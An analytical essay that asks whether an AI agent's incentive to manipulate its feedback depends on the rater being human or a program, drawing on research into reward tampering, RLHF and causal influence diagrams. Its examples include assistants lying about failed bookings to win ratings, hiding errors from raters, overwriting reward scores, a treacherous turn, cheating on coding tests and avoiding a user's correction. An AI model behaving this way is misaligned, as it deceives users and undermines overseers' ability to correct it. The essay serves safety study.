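# Does an Agent's Incentive to Manipulate Depend on Who Gives the Feedback, or Only on the Signal?

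## The question and the background it needs

Many machine-learning systems learn from feedback. The system acts, a judge evaluates the action, and a learning algorithm uses the evaluation to change how the system acts in future. The judge can be a person, a computer program, or a person working through a program. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, worry that such a system may learn to manipulate its judge instead of doing its task. It might flatter a person, or exploit or rewrite a program. It is much less clear whether the danger depends on who or what the judge is.

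In early 2021, Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, put a version of this question to Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. They were debating in the comments on the results of the 2019 Review, the online forum LessWrong's review of that year's posts. Shah described experiments in which short programs split hard questions into easier ones and a model learned from the results. He asked whether those models had an incentive to manipulate the programs and, if not, whether anything would change if a human replaced the programs and gave "literally identical feedback". Garrabrant might reply that the models did have such an incentive, because any agent may want to seize control of its own reward. In that case, Shah asked why the same would not hold for every system that learns from a feedback signal, human or automated.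 Garrabrant answered that in practice the swap would make no difference, though he had a reservation about systems that can tell they are dealing with a human.

### Iterated amplification and human models

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) ran the experiments in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* to test a method they called iterated amplification. The method is meant for tasks that no single person can perform or even judge. A human expert H receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and passes it to the current model X. H reads the subanswer, asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer. The paper calls this team of one human and several copies of the model Amplifyᴴ(X). The model then learns to predict the team's answer directly. At first X answers at random, so it gives H no help. Once X has learned to answer the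 questions that H can answer unaided, H can use X's answers to work out harder questions, which X then learns to answer too. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as repeatedly training a model to imitate a human who has access to that model, and adds in a footnote that an actual human need not always be present.

The 2018 experiments involved no humans. The five tasks were puzzles, such as following an item through up to 64 applications of a permutation or finding the distance between two points in a graph, and a hand-written algorithm split them into smaller questions. (To find where an item lands after 40 applications, for example, a program can find where it lands after 20, and then where the item at that place lands after 20 more.) Learning took tens of thousands of examples of such splitting, while ordinary supervised learning took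 tens of millions of ready-made answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that this left open whether people can split up real-world tasks. In a post for OpenAI, where they did the work, Christiano and Amodei expected later versions to include human feedback, so the method's inventors had planned roughly the swap in Shah's question.

The swap mattered because of an argument in Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), which urged safety researchers to put more effort into AI systems that work without models of human preferences, judgement or behaviour. One reason it gave was that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a system that predicts people well already has much of what it needs to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant counted iterated amplification among the approaches with human modelling built into the basic setup, but they thought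 some of its technical results might carry over to a setup without human modelling if a purely algorithmic system replaced the source of human feedback.

Shah asks about the reverse replacement, in which a human gives the same feedback as the program. If this doesn't change the agent's incentives, the mere presence of a human judge cannot be the source of the danger. If it does, taking people out of the loop adds some safety and might be worth doing even if it is very difficult. It would be difficult, since Kumar and Garrabrant themselves found it unclear how to specify useful tasks in complex domains without drawing on what humans want.

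### An assistant and its rater

The amplification experiments used supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. Worries about manipulation come up more often in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the scores they receive. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications of their method would eventually use reinforcement learning.

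Suppose a company trains an assistant that books travel. A customer writes in, the assistant replies and uses a booking tool, and at the end the assistant receives a rating between 0 and 1. The rating comes from the customer in one version of this setup and from a program that scores the transcript in the other.

Each reply or use of the tool is an *action*. The assistant's *policy* assigns a probability to every possible action given the conversation so far, and the assistant samples its next action from those probabilities. An *episode* is one complete run, which here is a single conversation. The rating is the *reward*, and the goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected reward.

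A common way to search is the *policy gradient*. The policy depends on a large set of adjustable numbers θ, and after an action a in situation s that earned reward r, the algorithm makes the change

new θ = old θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to the action, ∇ is the direction in which θ must move to raise that probability fastest, and α sets the size of the step. High rewards therefore make the action more likely by a large step and low rewards by a small one. The rater enters this rule only through the number r.

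A two-reply example makes the effect visible. The booking tool has failed, and the assistant can either admit the failure or claim success. Let p be the probability of the false claim, controlled by a single θ through the usual S-shaped curve, and suppose the false claim would earn r_false and the admission r_true. Averaged over the two replies, the expected step is

α · p(1 − p) · (r_false − r_true)

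The bracket at the end gives the direction in which training pushes the agent. A customer who cannot see the tool's error message might rate the false claim 0.9 and the admission 0.3, so training would push the agent towards lying. A scoring program with access to the airline's records would reverse the two ratings, and training would then push the agent towards the admission.

The factor p(1 − p) gives the strength of the push, and it falls to zero as p does. It is 0.09 at p = 0.1 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. At p = 0 there is no push, however well the lie would have scored, because an assistant never receives a rating for a reply it never tries. What an agent can learn about its rater therefore depends heavily on *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not yet look best.

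Harmful behaviour may need very little exploration to emerge, though. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots in several settings, including one with a failing booking tool much like this one. They used a different update rule, found better-scoring replies only through random sampling, and started from a model that safety training had left almost entirely well behaved. Harmful behaviour, including lies about bookings, still appeared within a few rounds of training. The "users" in those experiments were themselves language models, so the distinction between human and automated raters is less clear than it sounds.

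### Source, channel and signal

The *source* is whatever judges the assistant's behaviour, which could be a person (here, the customer), a program or a mixture of the two. The *signal* is r, the number that reaches the learning algorithm. The *channel* is everything between the two, such as the rating form, the network connection and the database that stores ratings until the next round of training.

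*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal version. The user's true feedback is D = δ(S, K), a judgement of some query K in situation S. The agent receives only D̃ = c(S′, K, D), where S′ is the situation after the agent has acted and c is a "corruption function" that may alter the judgement before it reaches the agent. With no interference, D̃ equals D. If the assistant can write to the ratings database, a customer's 0.3 may arrive as a 1 even though the customer's opinion hasn't changed.

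Their own example concerns the source of the feedback. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and learns behaviour that shifts the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, or towards a habit of giving high marks. The form and the database work perfectly, but the rating no longer measures what the designers cared about. To cover both this example and the overwritten database, c must include changes to the user as well as changes to the wiring, so the mathematics does not distinguish a corrupted source from a corrupted channel.

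It is still useful to distinguish the source, the signal and the channel. Shah's comparison changes the source, holds the signal fixed and doesn't mention the channel. If the assistant can write to the database, it can do so whether customers or a program fill it, and an argument about human psychology is irrelevant to that access.

### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the *observed* reward, which the agent receives. An agent can make the two diverge by *reward tampering*, which is changing the process that produces the reward, or by *reward gaming*, which is exploiting a flaw in that process without changing it.

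Suppose the scoring program gives marks for each confirmation number in the transcript. An assistant that invents confirmation numbers is gaming the program, and one that edits the code so that every transcript scores 1 is tampering with it. Everitt and colleagues make this distinction more exact for the reward function, the part of the process that turns information about the situation into a number. Designers assume that certain conditions will hold, typically that the agent will not touch the function's code or the feedback that trains it. Tampering is influence on the function that makes one of those conditions fail. The line between gaming and tampering therefore depends partly on what the designers assumed. A standard formal description of the environment does not mark any part of it as the reward function, so we cannot use it to tell whether tampering took place.

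A human rater has no code to compare before and after, and researchers disagree about when influencing one counts as tampering. Everitt and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They count this as tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content. Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" for their chatbots, which lied about bookings and encouraged users' harmful wishes to win a thumbs-up. They would reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people, such as changes to their preferences or values. They grant that one could also describe their cases mathematically as the agent modifying the user's reward function.

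Some of this is only a choice of words, but it affects which remedies make sense. A safeguard that keeps the rater's standards unchanged does not help a customer whose standards are fine but who cannot see the error message. Since every conversation changes a person a little, a ban on changing the rater would rule out ordinary helpfulness. *Manipulation* is the more useful word for comparing humans with programs. It means influencing either kind of source so that its signal rises without the work being better, and it can include both tampering and gaming.

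### What "incentive" can mean

In the same exchange, Shah said he did not see what "internal incentives" to manipulate were, except perhaps if one pictures a superintelligent agent that maximises a utility function. The term is unclear partly because people use "incentive" for a property of the objective, the learning process, or the agent that training produces.

An incentive to manipulate exists in the objective when manipulation would increase reward. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system can increase its reward by influencing the user's opinions. This follows from the decision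 problem and its best policies, so one can work it out before training a system.

An incentive exists in the learning process when training pushes the learner towards the behaviour. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that a setup can have an incentive in the objective without having one in the learning process. They call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour at above-chance rates.

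They built a small prediction problem to test for the difference. A learner predicts two random quantities with mean zero, so the intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable at the next step, which reduces future errors. Ordinary gradient descent, which reduces only the present error at each step, kept to the intended answer. The researchers then added an outer loop, in which several learners train in parallel and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. With this loop, learners could fail the test badly by predicting above 0.5 to reduce later errors, even though the measure of error had not changed. Uesato and colleagues further divide the learning-process sense into the direction of a single update and the policy that training finally settles on.

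The remaining sense concerns what the trained agent wants. Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would no longer want to water them if they were sure to grow anyway.

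One of their examples is a video recommender that earns reward when its user watches. The user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and watches anything that matches that preference or is addictive. Matching the preference and always serving addictive content both earn full reward, so the objective gives no reason to expect one policy over the other. The two cases differ in which policy the agent has settled on and why.

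The same test works on the travel assistant if we fix its rating at 1 whatever it replies. An assistant that lied to get the rating would have no reason to keep lying, while one in which high ratings had merely built up a habit of reporting success would carry on as before. The test is less reliable when applied to behaviour alone. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition matches the agent's reasons if the agent responds optimally to such changes and adapts only to gain utility. Real trained networks may well not meet these conditions, in which case the proof doesn't establish whether the definition matches their reasons.

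Researchers disagree about which kind of assistant usually results from training. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that agents trained with policy-gradient methods like those above generally do not optimise reward. Others expect capable systems to pursue reward for its own sake, or to end up with some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that all these hypotheses have the same justification, which is that an AI with any of these motives would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that the assumptions that make a reward-seeking AI plausible also make a family of similar motives plausible. Ratings alone therefore seem to be weak evidence about motive. This matters because, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, very similar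 or identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

### How the senses come apart

Suppose customers give the assistant higher ratings once they have learned, over several months, to expect little from it. Lowering their expectations then improves ratings over the whole period, so the objective contains an incentive to do it. But if each conversation is its own episode, and training credits each reply only with that conversation's rating, no update connects the later high ratings to the replies that lowered expectations. Training therefore gives no systematic push towards lowering them. The result from Krueger and colleagues suggests how that push might return unintentionally. If the company keeps several versions of the assistant running and every quarter retains the one with the best ratings, that choice is an outer loop, and it could favour the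 version whose customers expect least.

The agent's motive can also outlast the conditions that produced it. An assistant rated by persuadable customers might come to want high ratings. If the company then switches to a scoring program on a separate machine, which checks each booking against the airline's records, manipulation no longer works. The assistant may still want high ratings and keep trying what used to work, at least until further training weakens the motive. The motive is harder to notice in the reverse order. An assistant trained under the scoring program might want ratings just as much but never show it, because honest work was the only way to get them. Its motive would first be tested when a persuadable customer rated it.

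Capability is separate from all of these. Uesato and colleagues write that whether a system tampers "depends on both its capability to tamper and its incentives". A language model can learn a great deal about persuasion from its training text before anyone rates its replies. A clumsy assistant may never manage to manipulate anyone, even in a setup that would strongly reward it. Krueger and colleagues therefore warn that a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, so good behaviour is poor evidence that the incentive is missing.

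Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal seems to combine incentive and ability, because it requires that the agent be "able to cause" the event. Their diagrams show whether the agent's actions can affect the reward process at all, and they add that the resulting goals matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them. If nothing an assistant does can affect a scoring program, even a highly skilled assistant has no opportunity to manipulate it. But a bug that no present assistant could find is still an opportunity, and a more capable assistant with the same training may find it.

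## What identical signals guarantee, and what they do not

The argument that only the signal matters is short. Training produces a set of parameters, and these depend on the parameters at the start, the random draws along the way, and the stream of observations, actions and signals that the learning algorithm processes. In symbols,

θ_end = F(θ_start, ω, h)

where ω stands for the random draws and h for the stream. The source of the feedback can affect the result only through h. If a human and a program produce the same h, the two trained agents are the same, number for number. Any disposition to manipulate that one of them has, the other has too.

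The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks swapping the feedback source matters has to reject one of them. They might deny that these inputs determine the result, that the source affects training only through the signal, or that a human and a program could ever produce the same signals.

### Whether the inputs fix the result

On ordinary hardware, identical signals do not quite guarantee identical results. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train agents that allocate an investment portfolio. Runs with the same random seed started from the same weights, yet repeated runs of one configuration on one device ended with excess returns ranging from −83% to +307%. The seed does not fix the order in which a graphics processor does its arithmetic, and that order affects the result because a computer rounds after every addition. (a + b) + c can therefore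 differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and this tiny difference can grow over 1,200 episodes.

Engineers can remove this noise, though doing so slows training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of the additions, the order of the training data and the random draws for a language model of 1.6 billion parameters. Anyone can replay a step of its training on a home computer and get the same bits. Reinforcement learning can also be made reproducible, at least on a small scale. In the reward-hacking experiments of *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), reinforcement-learning runs produced identical weights when they started from the same saved model and used the same machine and code.

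Rounding errors do not depend on who gave the rating, so they don't support the view that human feedback is special. We can make the formula true again by counting the order of the arithmetic among the random draws, or we can conclude only that the same stream gives the same *spread* of possible agents, whichever source produced it. The weaker conclusion is probably more useful, because single runs vary so much that comparing one agent trained by a human with one trained by a program would tell us very little.

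### Other ways for the source to get in

Identical signals guarantee identical training only if the source affects the system only through those signals. Garrabrant's one reservation about the swap concerns a case where this assumption fails. A system that is told, or can deduce, that it is dealing with a human might disregard what the signals encourage and carry out a "treacherous turn", cooperating until it is in a position to turn on its overseers. He added that in such a world we have probably already lost, and that he was not focusing on it.

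A line in the prompt announcing that a person will rate the conversation puts the source into the agent's observations. A document about the company's rating team, read during earlier training, puts it into the starting parameters before the first rating arrives. Not a single rating has to change in either case. (One could insist that the prompt is part of the stream, and so keep the premise that the source enters only there. But then the two streams differ, and identical signals still fail to guarantee identical agents.)

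The effect can occur without a treacherous turn. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained three versions of a small language model on the same deliberately slanted political articles. The prompts carried correct labels for the editorial slant in one version, random labels in another, and no labels in the third. When the researchers asked for unbiased answers, the model trained with correct labels was even-handed 65% of the time and the other two about 50%. An automated judge from the same family as the model that wrote the articles scored the answers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

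Their other experiment is closer to manipulation. A model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and the reward for approving a wrong answer depended on how suggestible an imagined evaluator was. All versions used the same reward rule. Models trained with accurate labels for suggestibility approved 22% of wrong answers when the label at test time described an evaluator who could not be swayed, compared with about 48% for models trained with random labels or none. The 22% is an average over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to use the labels, and in three it stayed sycophantic.

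Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about the grader, held in a model's starting parameters, affect its behavior. They took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, and trained copies further on invented documents about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership wants. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader's preferences, but did not mention replacing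 a program with a person. Still, a model this sensitive to beliefs about its grader would presumably react to learning that the grader is human, if it expects humans to reward different things.

A model's beliefs about how it is graded can also change what it learns from reward. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, rewarded a model for passing coding tests that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in unrelated situations, such as one that gave them a chance to frame a colleague. When the training prompt described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but showed little of this wider misalignment. The researchers tried to get the same benefit by giving the model documents with a similar message before reinforcement learning began, but misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than without them (0.25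 to 0.36). The reward rule was the same throughout, though the models did not receive strictly identical signals, because a different prompt also leads a model to try different answers. Still, the results suggest that a signal's effect depends on what the learner takes it to mean.

Some evidence suggests that language models can deduce something about who is grading them. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that they can partly identify which family of models they are talking to, and that they adapt their answers to a judge whose identity they know. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied reasoning about feedback and oversight in o3 and newer models. According to OpenAI's account, during parts of their capabilities training, models increasingly reasoned about how a scenario is rewarded, graded or overseen. Garrabrant's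 exception could seem unlikely to matter in 2021, when the example under discussion was a small model learning permutations. It is much harder to dismiss for a current language model, which has been trained on a lot of text about how people train such models.

### Three strengths of "identical"

Suppose the agent has no clue about its source beyond the signals. "Literally identical feedback" can still mean several things.

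In the weakest sense of "identical signals", the two sources gave the same signals in the episodes that happened, which I will call having the same *record*. In a stronger sense, they have the same *response function*, meaning that for each action the agent might take, including attempts to influence them, both would return the same signal. In the strongest sense, they also behave alike after training, when the agent is in use.

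The travel assistant from the previous section shows the difference, this time with a wider rating scale. It can book the trip honestly, flatter its rater, or overwrite the score in the ratings file. The human rater likes flattery but checks the file by hand and gives nothing to an assistant that has altered it. The program ignores flattery and accepts whatever number is in the file.

| Action | Signal from the human | Signal from the program |
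|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1 | 1 |
| Flattery | 2 | 0 |
| Overwriting the score | 0 | 3 |

If the assistant has only ever done honest work, its feedback is all ones whichever source gives it, so both sources produce the same updates and the same agent.

Now suppose the assistant does honest work with probability 0.98 and each of the other actions with probability 0.01, and it tries one of those other actions once. It has one adjustable number per action, and the policy-gradient rule uses a step size of 0.1. If the human is rating, a single act of flattery raises the probability of flattery from 1% to about 1.5%. If the program is rating, flattery earns zero reward and nothing changes. Overwriting the score once changes nothing under the human, but under the program it raises the probability of overwriting from 1% to about 1.8%. The human-rated assistant therefore moves toward flattery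 and the program-rated one toward tampering with its score, although how quickly either gets there depends on how often it tries the act again.

The same record guarantees the same incentive to manipulate if "incentive" means what training has done to the agent so far, but not if it means what the objective favors. Flattery is the best policy under the human and overwriting is the best policy under the program, even before the assistant has tried either. The incentive in the objective depends on what the signal would be if the assistant did these things, and a record of honest work contains no information about that.

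Much of the exchange between Shah and Garrabrant is about this difference. Garrabrant thought that a model learning permutations could not manipulate the program that split up its questions, and so was not pushed to do so. He still felt that there was "some weird counterfactual incentive" to manipulate it, which he could not define and which he agreed did not affect what happens in the system. Shah replied that such incentives arise in any situation and don't matter in practice, because training never invokes them. Garrabrant may have been thinking of the table's entries for actions nobody has tried. Shah is right that these entries produce no updates, but they could start to matter if training continues and the agent explores more, or if the agent ends up with a goal that the record left undetermined and that makes those actions attractive.

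With the same response function, none of this can separate the agents. Both start with the same parameters and random draws, so they take the same first action. The sources return the same signal, the algorithm makes the same update, and the argument repeats at the next step. It works for any random seed and any length of training, and the objectives are the same as well. (If a source is partly random, as people are, its response function gives a probability for each signal, and the conclusion applies to the spread of agents.)

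This condition is very demanding, however. A human with the program's response function would have all of the program's weaknesses and none of those that make people worry about human raters. They would have to be unmoved by flattery, for example, and award a 3 for an overwritten score. It is easy to imagine such a person in the permutation experiments, where the model only returns short answers to narrow questions and a patient person could follow the written procedure. The condition will almost never hold exactly for an assistant that can write anything to a customer, so Shah's hypothetical is realistic there only as a statement about the record.

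### The same agent among people

Even two agents with identical parameters can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the company stops training both copies of the assistant while they still flatter in 1% of conversations. One copy then serves a million customers, and the other exchanges a million messages with airlines' booking software. Each produces about ten thousand flattering messages. Some customers will buy a trip they do not need, while the booking software will ignore the compliments or return an error.

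A program that matched a customer's ratings perfectly would still not spend money, trust the next answer a little more or less, or tell its friends, as a customer does. The strongest reading of "identical" rules out these differences, but then the comparison is hardly between humans and programs any more.

Deployment can also make the agents differ. If the company keeps training on ratings, the copy that serves customers will sooner or later try flattery on someone who rewards it. A motive that training never exposed can also affect behavior later. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. The two models behave differently when the grader's preferences change or when there is no grader.

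### How a rater's limits shape its responses

Even if only the response function matters directly, the traits people associate with human raters still matter a great deal, because they help determine that function. The best-developed theory here concerns raters who see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict their preferences, and an agent trains on those predictions.

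Let G be the true value of a sequence of events to the human. The human sees only some observations of that sequence, forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges the sequence by the average value of those possibilities, G_obs. For a policy π, let J(π) be the average of G and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues prove that if each sequence always produces the same observations, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the one that looks best to the human.

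How can a worse policy look best? Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the core of the answer as one inequality. Let Δ(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π) be the rater's average error about a policy. Let π\* be a truly optimal policy, and π_obs one that looks optimal but isn't. Since π_obs looks at least as good as π\*,

J(π_obs) + Δ(π_obs) ≥ J(π\*) + Δ(π\*)

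and therefore

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π\*) ≥ J(π\*) − J(π_obs) > 0.

The rater's error must favour the worse policy by at least as much as that policy loses in true value. This can happen only if the rater overestimates the worse policy more than the better one, or underestimates it less. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation* and the second, when it comes at the expense of the real task, *overjustification*. Their main theorem is that if a suboptimal policy looks optimal and the truly optimal policy doesn't, the suboptimal policy must show at least one of the two.

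In the paper's example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs two pieces of software and the human sees only a log. The second installation may fail, and the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second piece, the human assigns probability p to the agent having tried, failed and hidden the error, and 1 − p to it never having tried. With illustrative values of 0 for not trying, −5 for a visible failure and −6 for a hidden one, such a log is worth −6p to the human. This is better than a visible failure whenever p is below 5/6, so the agent learns to hide errors from anyone who isn't very suspicious. In simulations, the agent switched away from hiding exactly where the theory predicted.

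The agent's abilities and the installation task are the same on both sides of that threshold, and only p, a fact about the rater, has changed. Daniel Filan raised a version of this point in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Emmons, who worked on the paper. Filan observed that whether a policy counts as deceptive can depend on how bad the human is at forming true beliefs, even if the robot stays the same. Emmons replied that the definition deliberately makes no claim about what goes on inside the agent. It covers an agent that has no model of how humans form beliefs but found by trial and error that some behaviour earns more approval.

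That makes the result less specific to humans than it first appears. A program that reads the same log and treats silence as acceptable has the same response function as a trusting person, so both reward an agent for keeping failures out of sight. Something similar happened in the coding environment that Jose and Stastny built, where one way to cheat was to end the program before any tests ran. No test had failed, so the checker accepted the result. Models that learned to cheat in that environment, with hints in the prompt about how to do it, were cheating almost every time by the end of training.

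Too much suspicion can also lead to manipulation. In the example of overjustification, a successful installation is normally silent, which the human prefers. But a human who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job will rate a long, irritating log more highly, so the agent learns to produce one. This fits the definition of manipulation used here because the signal rises while the work gets worse, even though the human's beliefs become more accurate.

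Lang and colleagues show that two people who give identical feedback may still value outcomes differently. In the installation example, a successful run looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The feedback therefore reveals only an average value for the two cases, and no amount of it can show how much the human minds the suppression. For this reason, knowing exactly what a rater believes does not always let designers correct for the rater's limited view. When Lang and colleagues gave the learner a simulated human's exact beliefs, it found the truly best policy in three of four test cases where the standard method had failed. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors because the feedback left open whether hiding was bad.

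A more modest fix is to give the model that learns the human's preferences only what the human saw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests this for cases where the human's only limitation is a restricted view. A model given more may attribute a high rating to details the human never noticed, such as the command that hid the error.

The theorem applies much better to humans who see only part of what happened than to humans swayed by mood or persuasion. Lang and colleagues assume a human who has no changing internal state and who, unlike real people, weighs up expected values. They also assume that what the human sees depends on the state of the world and not directly on the agent's actions, which excludes an assistant that tells its user that all went well. *RLHS* (2025) allows an internal state that can include the rater's emotions and focus of attention,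 and argues that RLHF goes wrong in a similar way whenever the human is significantly uncertain, including about the future.

Once a rater has such a state, the signal for an action depends on what came before it. A customer whom the assistant cheered up an hour ago may give a higher rating for the same booking. The response function must then include the whole history, and a human matches a program only if both give the same signal for every action after every possible history. A program with a memory can also give signals that depend on history. If it scores each conversation against the average of the last hundred, an assistant could raise its later scores by doing badly for a while first.

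## The feedback source in a causal influence diagram

A response function gives the signal for every possible behaviour, but it doesn't show how the behaviour affects the signal. The travel assistant could raise its rating by the same amount by booking a better trip or by putting the customer in a good mood. Researchers distinguish these causes by drawing the situation as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph of an agent's decisions, its rewards and the events that connect them.

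### Nodes, arrows and the path test

Squares in the diagram are *decision nodes*, which represent the agent's choices. Diamonds are *utility nodes*, and the agent tries to maximise their expected total. Circles are *chance nodes*, which represent everything else. A solid arrow into a circle or diamond means that the node at its start can causally affect the node at its end. A dotted arrow into a square is an *information link*, which means that the agent knows the value of the node at the arrow's start when making the decision. The arrows can't form a loop, so a process that repeats needs a separate copy of each node for every time step.

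For the travel assistant, the decision is its reply and the utility is the rating. One chance node could be what the rater believes about the booking. Solid arrows then run from the reply to the belief and from the belief to the rating. If the assistant has read the booking tool's error message, an information link runs from the message to the reply. The full model also includes the probability of each value a chance or utility node could take, given the values of the nodes that point to it. The agent chooses the probabilities for the decision node, and these are its policy.

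Causing an event is an instrumental goal for an agent only if the agent can cause the event and gains reward from it. Both conditions require a causal route. Everitt and colleagues point out in their paper on reward tampering that influencing a node X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward, meaning a chain of arrows that all point the same way.

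If there is no such path, the agent cannot have the instrumental goal, whatever the probabilities are and however capable it is. But a path alone never establishes the goal, because an arrow from the rater's mood to the rating means only that mood can affect the rating. If a good mood raises the rating from 0.3 to 0.6, the assistant has a reason to cheer the rater up. If the rater gives 0.3 in any mood, the assistant has no such reason, yet the diagram is the same.

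In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this test for diagrams with a single decision. They imagine that the agent's choice affects the reward only through X, while everything else stays as it would be under the agent's best policy. If some choice would then change the expected reward, and this holds for every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. This incentive requires a path from the decision to X, because otherwise no choice could change X, and a path from X to the reward, because otherwise changing X could not change the reward. They also prove that whenever both paths exist, some set of probabilities creates the incentive, so no test based only on the arrows could rule out more.

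The requirement that the path start at the agent's own decision corrected an earlier definition. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this definition required only that the agent would gain from controlling X if it could. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive for its opponent to resign immediately. The correction matters for feedback sources because nearly any agent would gain if its scoring program gave full marks for everything, whether or not the agent could affect the program.

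### Two routes to the reward

To model reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues start from a standard description of reinforcement learning. At each time step t the world is in a state S_t, the agent takes an action A_t, and the next state depends on both. They then split the reward function in two. Θ_t stands for the parameters of the reward function that is actually running at time t, which could be lines of code or the weights of a trained scoring model. Θ\* stands for the parameters the designers intend. The two rewards are

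observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

intended reward = R(S_t; Θ\*)

The next parameters, Θ_{t+1}, depend on the current parameters, Θ\*, the state and the agent's action. The dependence on Θ\* represents a user correcting the reward function, and the dependence on the action represents the agent's influence. The agent's actions do not affect Θ\*, so the designers' intentions never change in this model.

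The first action can now reach the next reward by two routes:

intended path: A_1 → S_2 → R_2

tampering path: A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2

On the first path, the agent improves the world and the reward function gives a higher reward as a result. On the second path, the agent changes how the reward function scores the world. The second path also continues into later steps, through A_1 → Θ_2 → Θ_3 → R_3, so one successful change can keep increasing the reward. Since Θ_2 lies on a path from a decision to a reward, the test can't rule out tampering as an instrumental goal, and Everitt and colleagues conclude only that a standard agent *may* have it. The one exception they give is when the running reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, because the agent then has nothing to gain from changing it.

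Their example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The designers want diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. At each step the observed reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each parameter is represented by a tile on the grid, and stepping on the tile flips the parameter between −1 and +1. The user is also a tile, and visiting it sets the parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out reversed, so the agent initially earns reward for rocks and loses it for diamonds. The designers assume the agent will visit the user tile and avoid the parameter tiles, but nothing in the grid forces it to do either.

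Counting just one rock and one diamond, the reward at each step once the objects are in place would be:

| What the agent does | Θ_rock | Θ_diamond | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and delivers the rock | +1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Visits the user and delivers the diamond | −1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond tile and delivers both | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |

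An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. It needs to flip only one tile to do this if it keeps away from the user. The paper's grid has more rocks than diamonds, so even an agent that never touches a parameter tile can earn more by avoiding the correction than by accepting it.

A "standard" agent here is one that plans to maximise whatever rewards it will observe, including rewards from a reward function it has altered. Agents that judge their plans by the current reward function, or that treat corrections as evidence about Θ\*, can behave quite differently in the same grid.

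The user in this example is a square on the floor that resets two numbers. It has no beliefs or feelings, so the agent cannot flatter it. The best policy would be the same if the square were labeled "update server".

### Function, feedback and inputs

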